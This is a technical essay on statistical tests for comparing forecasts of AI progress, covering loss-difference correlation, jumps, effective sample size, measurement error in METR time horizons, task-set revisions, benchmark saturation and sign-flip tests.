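| 1 | 78% | 78% |

As the correlation rises, power falls at first because persistent shocks make the average less precise. At a correlation of ρ, the long-run variance is 1/(1 − ρ)² times the variance of a shock, so it is 16 times as large at 0.75 as at zero. When the correlation is close to 1, the test rejects more often again whether or not the forecasts differ, so a rejection is no evidence that they do. Using only one wave reduces the false alarm rate at a correlation of 0.9 to 9%, but it also reduces power to 14%.

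Poor forecasts tend to have persistent errors, so it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a bad one than that it beats one nearly as good. In the 2025 version of their study, Coroneo and Iacone compared two forecasts of euro-area inflation over 44 quarters. One came from an equation that used the previous quarter's inflation, and the other was a ten-year rolling average. One quarter ahead, the equation had an average squared error of 0.14, against 0.97 for the rolling average. But neighbouring loss differences had a correlation of 0.85. The slow-wave test with three waves gave a statistic of 2.09, short of the critical value of 2.45, so a sevenfold difference in squared error was not significant. A version with Bartlett weights narrowly rejected equal accuracy.

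The same thing could happen in AI forecasting if an analyst compares a frequently refitted curve with a line that nobody has updated. If growth has sped up, the line will be too low for one release after another, and its persistent errors will make its poor record harder to confirm statistically.

Coroneo and Iacone advise checking the dependence of the loss differences before running the test of predictive ability. They suggest a unit root test, whose null hypothesis is that shocks never fade. In the inflation example, the unit root test did not reject this hypothesis for the one-quarter-ahead loss differences, which was a warning not to rely on the comparison. But unit root tests have low power in short records, so failing to reject the hypothesis does not show that shocks are permanent.

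### Testing for a changing advantage

Economists have often seen the ranking of forecasts change. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, reviews several cases, including equations for stock returns that did well during the oil shocks of the early 1970s and later did worse than a simple historical average. Rossi therefore recommends measuring accuracy over parts of the record rather than relying on one overall average.

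Rossi also warns against using a break in the series as a sign that the ranking has changed. If growth jumps to a faster rate, as it did on some measures when reasoning models arrived, two forecasts may become too low by the same amount, leaving their loss difference at zero. The ranking can also change without a break, as in the earlier example with growth of 3.2 doublings a year, where the growth rate stayed constant but a different forecast became the better one.

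Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test for such cases. The analyst moves a window of k results along the record and calculates for each position

F = (sum of the loss differences in the window) / (σ̂√k)

where σ̂² is the long-run variance estimated from the whole record. This is a Diebold-Mariano statistic for part of the data. The test uses the largest absolute value of F, and its null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero at every date. Because the test searches over many windows, it needs a higher critical value than 1.96. The 5% two-sided value is 3.01 when each window covers 30% of the record and 3.39 when it covers 10%.

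Searching window by window is worthwhile when an advantage lasts for a good part of the record. In *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) simulated 80 results in which one forecaster's information became noisier for the last 20. When the variance of that noise quadrupled, the fluctuation test with 30% windows detected the change 88% of the time and the Diebold-Mariano test 55%. If the advantage is constant, the search reduces power. In a later version of the study, Iacone and colleagues simulated 40 results with a constant advantage, which the Diebold-Mariano test detected 79% of the time. The fluctuation test detected it 58% of the time with 30% windows and 22% with 10% windows.

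The test needs long windows because it assumes that the average within each window is approximately normal. A window covering 30% of the record contains 24 results if the record has 80, but only two or three if it has nine, which is too few for the approximation. Even with 80 results, correlation can cause too many false alarms. When neighbouring results had a correlation of 0.5, the test with 30% windows gave false alarms 14.5% of the time at the 5% level.

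Drift in the loss difference also inflates σ̂. After two years of monthly results on curves A and B, the window with the largest expected advantage covers the last seven months. With the same variance estimate as before, the statistic for that window is typically about 2.9, just below the critical value of 3.01, even though the curves are two doublings apart by then.

Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for structural change to the mean of the loss differences. These tests can show that the relative accuracy of two forecasts has changed, but not which one is better overall. If one forecast is better by the same amount throughout, the mean does not change, so the tests would not detect its advantage.

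### One very large miss

An advantage can also be concentrated in a single release. An enormous miss pushes the Diebold-Mariano statistic towards 1 or −1 instead of making it large.

The simplest case has n loss differences, all zero except one, which equals J. Their average is J/n. Their squares add up to J², so the sum of squared deviations from the average is

J² − n(J/n)² = J²(n − 1)/n

Dividing by n − 1 gives the usual sample variance, J²/n. The standard error of the average is the square root of (J²/n)/n, which is |J|/n. The statistic is therefore

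DM = (J/n) / (|J|/n) = ±1

The statistic does not depend on J or on the number of results. If one forecast misses a release while the other is exactly right, and they tie on all the others, the statistic is 1 whether the miss is three doublings or thirty. Other variance formulas change this value slightly. With Bartlett weights, a bandwidth of three, and nine results with the large miss in the middle, it is 1.26, which is below the critical value of 2.98.

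A rival's advantage can also stop being significant after a large miss by the reference forecast, even though the miss increases that advantage. Suppose that a rival has beaten the reference forecast by an average of 0.5 squared doublings on 24 releases, with a standard deviation of 1. The statistic is 2.45, which is significant. On the next release, the reference forecast is wrong by four doublings and the rival is exactly right, so the loss difference is 16. The rival's average advantage more than doubles, to 1.12, but the standard error triples, so the statistic falls to 1.72 and is no longer significant.

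Iacone and colleagues prove a general version for long records. What matters is how the jump J compares with σ√n, where σ² is the long-run variance of the other loss differences. If J grows more slowly than √n as the record gets longer, its effect disappears. If it grows faster, the absolute value of the statistic tends to 1, even when one forecast also has a steady advantage. In between, when J = c√n and the steady advantage is a/√n, the statistic behaves like

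(σZ + a + c) / √(σ² + c²)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The jump c appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and when it is very large the ratio approaches ±1.

A short record makes this problem more likely because σ√n is small. With nine releases and a σ of 0.5, σ√n is 1.5 squared doublings. The loss difference on a single release exceeds that if one forecast misses by 1.3 doublings and the other is exactly right.

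In the simulations, a large jump removed most or all of the test's power, even when it favoured the better forecast. In the case with 40 results, the noise had a standard deviation of about 1.3 and the power was 79% without a jump. A single jump of 13 in favour of the better forecast cut the power to 63%, a jump of 26 cut it to 10%, and a jump of 52 cut it to zero. The fluctuation test also loses power, even with wide windows, because it uses the same inflated variance. With 30% windows and a jump of 26, its power was 1%.

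### Finding a jump

Iacone and colleagues recommend two other procedures for short, extreme episodes. When the analyst knows the date of the suspected jump, they use the S test, which the econometrician Donald Andrews published in 2003. For a single suspect result at the end of the record, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the average of the whole record from the suspect loss difference and square the result.
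2. For each earlier loss difference, subtract the average of the other earlier ones and square the result.
3. Conclude that there was a jump if the number from the first step exceeds the 95th percentile of those from the second.

The S test compares the result in question with the spread of ordinary results. It does not assume that a single result is normally distributed, but it needs enough ordinary results to estimate their spread. If nothing unusual has happened and the loss differences are independent, the last of nine results has a one-in-nine chance of being the most extreme, so flagging it whenever it is the most extreme gives a false-alarm rate of about 11%. A 5% rate requires at least 19 earlier results.

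When the date is unknown, the analyst can use the MAX procedure, which David Harvey and other econometricians developed to detect periods when stock returns are predictable. The analyst divides the record into a training period, assumed to be stable, and a monitoring period. The procedure signals a jump if the largest squared loss difference in the monitoring period exceeds the largest in the training period. In large samples, its false-alarm rate equals the share of results that fall in the monitoring period. With three monitoring results, the rate is 3.6% (3/83) if there are 80 training results and 25% (3/12) if there are nine.

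Both procedures assume that loss differences are stationary until the jump. Diverging curves violate this assumption because their latest loss differences tend to be the largest even without a jump. An analyst who applied the MAX procedure to curves A and B would probably get a signal, but it would reflect the widening gap between them. The procedures also don't detect a constant advantage, so they complement tests of average accuracy.

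Iacone and colleagues applied all these methods to forecasts of American economic output in current dollars. They compared a survey of professional forecasters with a deliberately poor reference forecast that output would not change from the previous quarter. The table shows the results up to 2019 alongside those that include the first three quarters of 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic made output collapse and then rebound. A negative statistic favours the survey.

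| Measure | 2000 to 2019 | With three quarters of 2020 | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey's root mean squared error, relative to the reference | 0.47 | 0.40 | |
| Diebold-Mariano statistic | −5.76 | −1.75 | ±2.26 and ±2.25 |
| Fluctuation test, 30% windows | −5.41 | −2.38 | ±3.01 |
| Fluctuation test, 10% windows | −4.80 | −3.72 | ±3.39 |

The survey's forecasts for the crisis quarters were far better than the reference's, so its relative accuracy improved, but the difference was no longer significant under the Diebold-Mariano test. It was still significant under the fluctuation test with 10% windows. The MAX procedure gave a clear signal, since the largest loss difference in 2020 was 96.8 in absolute value, compared with 6.0 in the previous 20 years.

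The S test's result depended on how the analyst allowed for correlation among the three quarters. Without adjustment, the statistic was 7,576, against a critical value of 10.9. With correlations estimated from the years before 2020, it was 3,060 against 3.6. But with correlations estimated from the whole record, as Andrews had recommended, it was 0.21 against 1.92, so the test did not detect the jump during the pandemic. The jump had inflated the estimate used in the test, much as it does in the Diebold-Mariano test.

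### Whether to leave a jump out

Iacone and colleagues advise forecasters to leave such an episode out when they compare accuracy. This is sensible when the comparison concerns ordinary conditions. The survey and the no-change forecast did not differ on whether there would be a pandemic, and 20 years of other data were enough to show that the survey was better.

The advice to exclude an unusual episode works only if the episode is unrelated to the forecasters' disagreement. In AI forecasting, a jump may be what they disagree about. Someone who expects superexponential growth predicts that releases will rise further and further above the exponential trend. If an analyst drops the first release to rise above that trend as an outlier, the remaining record will favour the exponential forecast. Leaving out a long stall would similarly favour the superexponential forecast.

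The decision to exclude a jump should depend more on its cause than on its size. If METR corrects an error in its analysis or changes its set of tasks, the time horizon can jump without any change in what AI models can do. Analysts have good reason to remove or adjust for such a jump. A large gain from a new training method is part of the progress that forecasters were trying to predict, so it should stay in. Since the cause is often unclear at first, analysts should write down their exclusion rule before they see the results, and report the comparison both with and without the disputed release.

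The Diebold-Mariano test is uninformative about the jump even if the jump is kept in the record. The test treats one large loss difference as weak evidence about an average, because a single event is weak evidence of how often such events happen. But the event may still be strong evidence about which of two particular curves is right. Suppose a result two years after publication falls exactly on curve B, two doublings above curve A. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the result is about 3,000 times as likely under B as under A. If the standard deviation is one doubling, closer to the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, it is only about seven times as likely.

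## How much independent information the benchmark record holds

The formulas for a test's size and power depend on n, the number of results. But a list of AI benchmark scores usually contains fewer independent trials than entries, because a few companies build the models with similar methods and a few groups test them. Every score also has a measurement error. Some of these errors only reduce power, while others can make the worse forecast look like the better one.

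### The effective number of results

Suppose that n loss differences all have the variance σ² and that every pair of them has the correlation r. The variance of their average is

Var(d̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

An average of m independent results would have the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of results:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With a correlation of 0.3 between results, 12 releases provide as much information as about 2.8 independent ones (12/4.3). The table shows that adding releases helps little when results are correlated.

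| Releases | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 24 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 48 | 48 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand releases are worth only 3.3 independent ones.

An ordinary t-test on 12 such results gives a false alarm about 39% of the time at the 5% level. The test takes its standard error from the spread of the results around their average, and a component that all 12 share moves the average without changing that spread. Fixed-smoothing corrections have the same problem because they also use deviations from the sample average. An analyst therefore can't estimate a correlation common to the whole record from the record alone, and has to judge it from how the results came about.

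The relevant correlation, r, is between loss differences, not between scores. Time horizons and exam scores are highly correlated because both rise from year to year, but forecasters have already predicted most of that rise. When a correct forecast and a wrong one stay a constant gap apart, the loss difference varies only because outcomes deviate from the correct forecast, so r is the correlation between these deviations. If two forecasts cross, r can be negative for a release before the crossing and one after it, because an error that raises every measurement favours one forecast before the crossing and the other afterwards.

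### Shared origins

Some entries in the record are versions of the same AI model. METR's list includes two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and November 2023, and leaderboards often list one model several times with different settings for how long it reasons. A forecast that is too low for one version will usually be too low for another.

AI models from the same developer are also related, because they share data, code and staff. Alexander Barry's March 2026 re-estimate of time horizons for METR covered 20 AI models, with 11 from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic and one from Google. If loss differences had a correlation of 0.3 between models from the same developer and zero between models from different developers, those 20 results would hold as much information as 5.7 independent ones. Raising the correlation between different developers' models from zero to 0.1 would reduce that number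 to 4.4.

There is some evidence that models from the same developer share strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with the scores predicted from their single capability scale. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Someone forecasting scores on the coding benchmark would therefore tend to err in the same direction on several Claude models.

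Companies also adopt each other's methods. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains AI models on problems with automatically checkable answers. If such a method spreads through the industry within a year, a forecaster who didn't foresee it will underestimate every company's progress. Those errors count as about one independent piece of evidence, even if they cover ten releases.

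The AI models also face the same tasks. The set that METR introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks from 79 families of similar tasks, so an unusually easy family can raise many models' time horizons together. Repeated attempts at a task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, two attempts at the same task have a correlation of two thirds, and eight attempts give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

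*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) is a single-author audit of the public record on 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. It finds 71 quantitative results, 52 of them (73%) from METR. Costa divides one by the sum of the sources' squared shares to get 1.85 effective sources.

The audit appears to have counted METR's results twice. Costa's sample contains 26 systems with time horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian also found 26 AI models in METR's data. The 52 results are apparently the 50% and 80% time horizons of those 26. For each model, METR reads both horizons off one curve fitted to one set of attempts, so they are not separate measurements. Counting each model once leaves METR with 26 of 45 results, or 58%, and raises the effective number of sources to about 2.9. This makes METR's share smaller than the audit reports, but it also shortens the record. Neither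 figure is an effective number of trials, because different sources often test the same AI models.

### Frontier releases are record values

Analysts often keep only frontier releases, those that scored higher than every earlier AI model. This removes small and cheap models that nobody meant to be the best. But it also selects on measurement error, because a model can set a record when chance inflates its estimated score.

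Suppose five releases have the same true time horizon, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. On average, 2.3 of the estimates will set a new high, counting the first. The highest will be 0.58 of a doubling above the truth on average, a factor of about 1.5. The record would therefore show growth even without any progress.

The overestimate also grows with the measurement error. On average, the best of the five would be 0.29 doublings too high if the error had a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling, and 1.16 doublings too high if it had a standard deviation of one doubling. So the frontier will appear to speed up if measurements become less precise as AI models approach the limit of the test. Only the independent part of the error has this effect, since an error common to all five doesn't change their order.

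METR's figures show that the margin of a record can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On METR's first set of tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 set a record with a time horizon of 8.5 minutes, 57% longer than the March version's 5.4 minutes. On the second set, the November version's time horizon was 3.6 minutes and the March version's was 3.5.

Selecting record values also hides stalls. Suppose an exponential forecast predicts a doubling every four months, but progress stops for a year. Four new AI models come out that year, and all score just below the old record. None is a frontier release, so an analyst who evaluates the forecast only on frontier releases has no new data. The forecast incurs no loss, although it is three doublings too high by the end of the year. An analyst can avoid this by using the highest time horizon so far on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter.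 A stall then counts against the forecast, although the same lucky estimate may be the outcome for several quarters in a row.

Some releases are missing because nobody measured them. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable AI models, because it has limited capacity, prioritises evaluations relevant to certain risks, and publishes only estimates it is confident in. After its May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the AI models without time horizons. Gaps unrelated to capability would merely shorten the record, but if the strongest AI models are the hardest to measure and therefore more likely to be missing, the remaining results will favour forecasts of slower growth.

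### Whether more benchmarks add evidence

An analyst with 12 releases might hope to get more evidence by scoring forecasts on a dozen AI benchmarks. Factor analysis gives some idea of how much this would help. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied it to a leaderboard from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The main sample contained 96 AI models with scores on all 12 benchmarks, counting the same model at different settings separately. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. The first component explained 79% of the total variance, and no other component explained more than it might have in random data. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work, but even these did not form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

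These are correlations between scores, so putting 0.79 into the formula for the effective number would be a mistake. Part of the agreement comes from release date, which alone explained about half of the variance in the first factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the first of three factors explained 60% of the variance that the benchmarks share, down from 75%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero.

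Zhu also cites Ryan Kearns's earlier study of a different leaderboard, in which removing the effect of an AI model's size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. If loss differences had a correlation of 0.48 across benchmarks, 12 benchmarks would hold as much information as 1.9 independent ones.

Three factors would still hold more information than one, and Zhu found some support for this in a second test. The average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the professional-work benchmarks, while three factors explained 81%. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the average did better than the three factors. A single number therefore captures most of what the benchmarks measure, though perhaps not everything.

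The benefit of more benchmarks depends on where the noise comes from. Write the noise in a loss difference as u + v, where u belongs to the release and affects every benchmark, and v belongs to one benchmark. With n releases and k benchmarks, the variance of the average is

Var(d̄) = σᵤ²/n + σᵥ²/(nk)

Additional benchmarks reduce only the second term. If u and v have equal variances, scoring 12 releases on 12 benchmarks is as informative as scoring 22 releases on one. Even with unlimited benchmarks, the 12 releases could not be more informative than 24 releases scored on one. A surprise that affects all the releases would lower both figures.

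For the same reason, a forecast that does best on both METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index should not get credit for two independent successes, because the two measures are closely correlated and cover many of the same AI models. A benchmark that tests something different adds more new information, but it may not bear on the original forecast. METR's update of November 2026 included tasks that require judgment. In one of them, AI models designed new tests for AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Poor results on such tasks are evidence about how broad progress is, but they don't show that a forecast of time horizons on software tasks was too high.

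### Uncertainty in a single time horizon

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval spans three and a half doublings. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote for METR that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

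Kwa also pointed out that comparisons between AI models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because their performance is correlated. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If the set happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, it flatters every AI model that can attempt them. When two estimates have the same standard error s and their errors have a correlation c, the standard error of their difference is

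s × √(2(1 − c))

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If another estimate were equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference between the two would be 1.27 doublings if their errors were independent, 0.9 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 0.57 if the correlation were 0.8.

An error that raises all the measurements by the same factor also cancels when an analyst fits a curve to earlier releases and scores it on the next one, because the error raises both the forecast and the outcome. It doesn't cancel if the forecast is in hours and came from something else, such as an argument about what AI models will be able to do.

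### Noise and systematic error

Whether a measurement error can reverse a ranking depends on its average. If the true outcome is y and the measured one is y + e, the squared-error loss of forecast f₁ minus that of f₂ becomes

(f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂) + 2(f₂ − f₁)e

The second term averages zero if e averages zero and is unrelated to the gap between the forecasts. The noise then makes the loss differences more variable, which reduces the test's power, but the better forecast still has the lower expected loss. If e does not average zero, collecting more results will not remove the second term.

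Suppose an exponential forecast predicts 3 doublings of the time horizon by a certain date, a superexponential forecast predicts 4, and the true number is 3.4. The exponential forecast is closer. But if the test overstates the time horizon by 0.2 of a doubling, or 15%, the measured number is 3.6 and the superexponential forecast appears closer. Any overstatement of more than 0.1 of a doubling would reverse the ranking, because the true number is only 0.1 below the midpoint of the two forecasts, 3.5.

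METR's estimates can have larger errors than this, many of which affect recent AI models more than old ones. In an analysis for METR, Barry changed one choice at a time. The table shows the effects on the 50% time horizon.

| Change in the analysis | Claude Opus 4.6 or other recent AI models | Size in doublings | Other AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different curve for success against task length | Up to 35% lower | Up to 0.6 | Usually a smaller change |
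| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | 0.7 | Usually within 5% to 10% |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 36% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain | 0.65 | Little change before Opus 4.5 |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower | 0.15 to 0.2 | Smaller change |

Most of these changes lower the newest time horizons but barely affect earlier ones, so they would make recent growth look slower. In the earlier example, a steady curve and an accelerating one differ by 0.12 of a doubling after a year, and each of these changes is larger than that. But Barry found that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates within METR's confidence intervals, and regards task selection as the largest source of uncertainty.

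One of Barry's experiments shows how sensitive the newest estimates are to results on easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed these failures to successes, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered record was strictly better. The estimate fell because METR's logistic curve has to be shallow to allow for failures on easy tasks, and without them it is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Longer tasks would limit this effect, but the set Barry used contains none over 30 hours.

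Errors in the lengths of long tasks are a particular problem because they can distort the apparent rate of AI progress. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in this set that it puts at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Barry found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are also more likely to be too high than too low, because a task can reach the top of the list through an overestimate. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, warned that a systematic error in these lengths could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. If the true lengths were half the estimates, only AI models that reach those tasks would get time horizons that are too long, and the error would look like superexponential growth.

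An error that affects all tasks alike is less harmful. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the estimates with uncertainty in the human times included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

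This robustness supports broad statements about growth since 2019 more strongly than it supports fine comparisons between curves. If a doubling time of 196 days is 10% too long, it understates growth by 0.2 doublings a year.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, which creates another error that varies along the scale. When they allowed for this flat region, some of the time horizons between two and 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals. An AI model that improved only modestly while crossing the region could appear to have made three doublings of progress, and an analyst might mistake this for acceleration.

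METR's published figures partly avoid this jump because METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, which smooths over the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, METR's figures almost exactly match their own estimates of general ability on these tasks (R² of 0.996), but are a weaker match for their estimates of the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A forecast scored on METR's figures is therefore closer to a forecast of ability than you would expect from units of hours and minutes. The test could rank two curves differently if METR adopted Nguyen and Fithian's task-length estimates.

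### When the set of tasks changes

In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its tasks with version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. It also changed its testing software, which had a smaller effect than the task changes. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 AI models in the old record. The table shows seven of them and also gives each change in doublings.

| AI model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change in doublings |
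|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

Most of the new time horizon estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals. But the estimates for older AI models fell and those for recent ones rose, so the errors did not cancel out. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew 16-fold on the old tasks and 59-fold on the new ones. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, partly because METR had to keep the old estimates for the earliest AI models. For AI models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

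These two rates differ by 0.6 doublings a year. If one forecaster had predicted a doubling every 165 days and another every 131, the choice of version could have decided which did better. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers them an improvement. Its confidence intervals are meant to cover a completely new set of tasks. These two sets overlap heavily, so an ordinary replacement of tasks could change the results by more.

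Costa fitted a straight line relating time horizons on the two versions, measured in doublings. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies all time horizons by the same factor. Costa obtained a slope of 1.21 from seven AI models, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. METR's figures for the seven pairs in the table give a slope of 1.26, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.45, which supports Costa's conclusion that the new version stretches the scale. With a slope of 1.26, five doublings on version 1.0 become 6.3 on version 1.1.

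Such a line could convert a forecast made under one version into the units of another, but seven AI models are too few to do this precisely. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 with 80% power would take 31 models, if the noise and spread stayed the same. Analysts can avoid conversion by scoring a refitted curve entirely on one version, but the early fits then use measurements that nobody had at the time.

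Published forecasts don't offer this choice. About two weeks before METR introduced version 1.1, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. METR changed the tasks again in November, and Newsroom America describes the additions as far longer and more open-ended. Scoring Cotra's forecast fairly would require METR to report what the best AI model achieves on the tasks Cotra had in mind, but few of those tasks are hard enough to measure that model's ability.

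### Ceilings

An AI benchmark can separate forecasts only while AI models get a fair share of its tasks wrong. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

If capability rose steadily over those 14 months and scores followed the logistic curve in Epoch AI's method, the best score would have been between 20% and 80% for less than six months. With a frontier release every two months, only about three results would have fallen in that range. At 97.6%, a small gain in capability changes the score by less than a tenth as much as it would at 50%. An exponential and a superexponential forecast would both predict nearly full marks from then on, so their loss difference would be close to zero even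 if they predicted very different levels of capability.

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but the available tasks limit how long a horizon METR can measure reliably. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

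An outcome of "at least 16 hours" has no ordinary squared error. Recording it as exactly 16 would systematically favour low forecasts. If the true value were 32 hours, a forecast of 40 would be 0.3 of a doubling too high and a forecast of 16 would be a full doubling too low. With 16 as the recorded outcome, the lower forecast would score as perfect and the higher one would be 1.3 doublings off. Leaving the release out would also be a mistake, because it would discard evidence against forecasts well below 16 hours.

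One alternative is to score the probability each forecaster gave to a time horizon above 16 hours. This uses the information the measurement does provide, but it can't separate a forecast of 24 hours from one of 100 hours if both forecasters were nearly certain the result would exceed 16 hours.

Combining easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, postpones the problem of saturation. But most AI models still score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. As better models score higher, the difficulty estimates will change, and so may the capability estimates for models already on the scale. An analyst who scores forecasts of the index should therefore save each published version and decide in advance which one to score them against.

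## Methods built for small or unstable samples

The standard tests need many results and a stable loss difference, and the record of AI progress has neither. Besides the S test and the MAX procedure, which test for jumps, several methods can work with fewer results or with a loss difference that changes over time. They make up for the missing data with extra assumptions, and an analyst has to decide which assumptions are easiest to defend.

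### Sign-flip tests

A sign-flip test takes its critical value from the record instead of from a normal approximation. The test assumes that the loss differences are independent and, if the null hypothesis is true, symmetric about zero. Under the null, a difference of 0.5 is then as likely as one of −0.5, and all 2ⁿ ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the n observed sizes are equally likely. The analyst calculates the average for each sign pattern, and the p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. As Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh explain in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the test's false-alarm rate under these assumptions cannot exceed the stated level, however short the record.

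When one forecast wins every release, only the all-plus and all-minus patterns are as extreme as the real one. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, with five releases and 2/64, or 0.031, with six. As with counting wins, a two-sided test at the 5% level cannot reject with fewer than six releases.

Unlike a count of wins, the sign-flip test uses the size of each win. Suppose six loss differences are 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 1.1, 0.6 and −0.1. Counting five wins out of six gives a p-value of 0.22. The sign-flip test gives 0.0625, because only four of the 64 sign patterns have an average at least as far from zero as the real one. The sign-flip test also works better than an ordinary t-test when there is a single large miss. For the nine loss differences used earlier to illustrate the bootstrap, one of which was 2.4, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.16 and the sign-flip test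 gives 0.066.

The sign-flip test's main weakness is its assumption that the loss differences are distributed symmetrically about zero. With squared errors, this holds if the outcome is distributed symmetrically about the midpoint of the two forecasts. It fails if one forecast is usually slightly better but occasionally much worse. Suppose one release in ten is a breakthrough, and a forecaster who ignores that possibility beats a more cautious one by 0.2 squared doublings on ordinary releases but loses by 1.8 on breakthroughs. The two have the same expected loss. But 39% of records with nine releases contain no breakthrough, and in all of those the test rejects equal expected loss with a p-value of 0.004.

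The Diebold-Mariano test has the same fault. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, studies forecasts of rare events, such as intervals that should contain 99% of outcomes. While outcomes stay inside both intervals, the narrower one scores better by a margin known in advance, and this lead can be statistically significant regardless of which forecast is better. Coelho compared forecasts of losses on seven stock indices in 250-day windows. When a significant result favoured the less cautious forecast, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted it 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious one.

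Sign-flipping can also reduce dependence on a single loss function. Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, apply the same random signs under a class of loss functions and test whether one forecast is at least as good under all of them. But their theory concerns long records, and the one-sided test relies on an inequality that they conjecture but do not prove.

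### Groups of related releases

If releases within a group are correlated but the groups are independent, the analyst can give every release in a group the same sign. The sample size is then the number of groups, and a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six. The 20 AI models in METR's re-estimated record come from three companies, so grouping by developer could not give a p-value below 2/8. Grouping by half-year would work with six half-years, if errors in one half-year do not carry over into the next.

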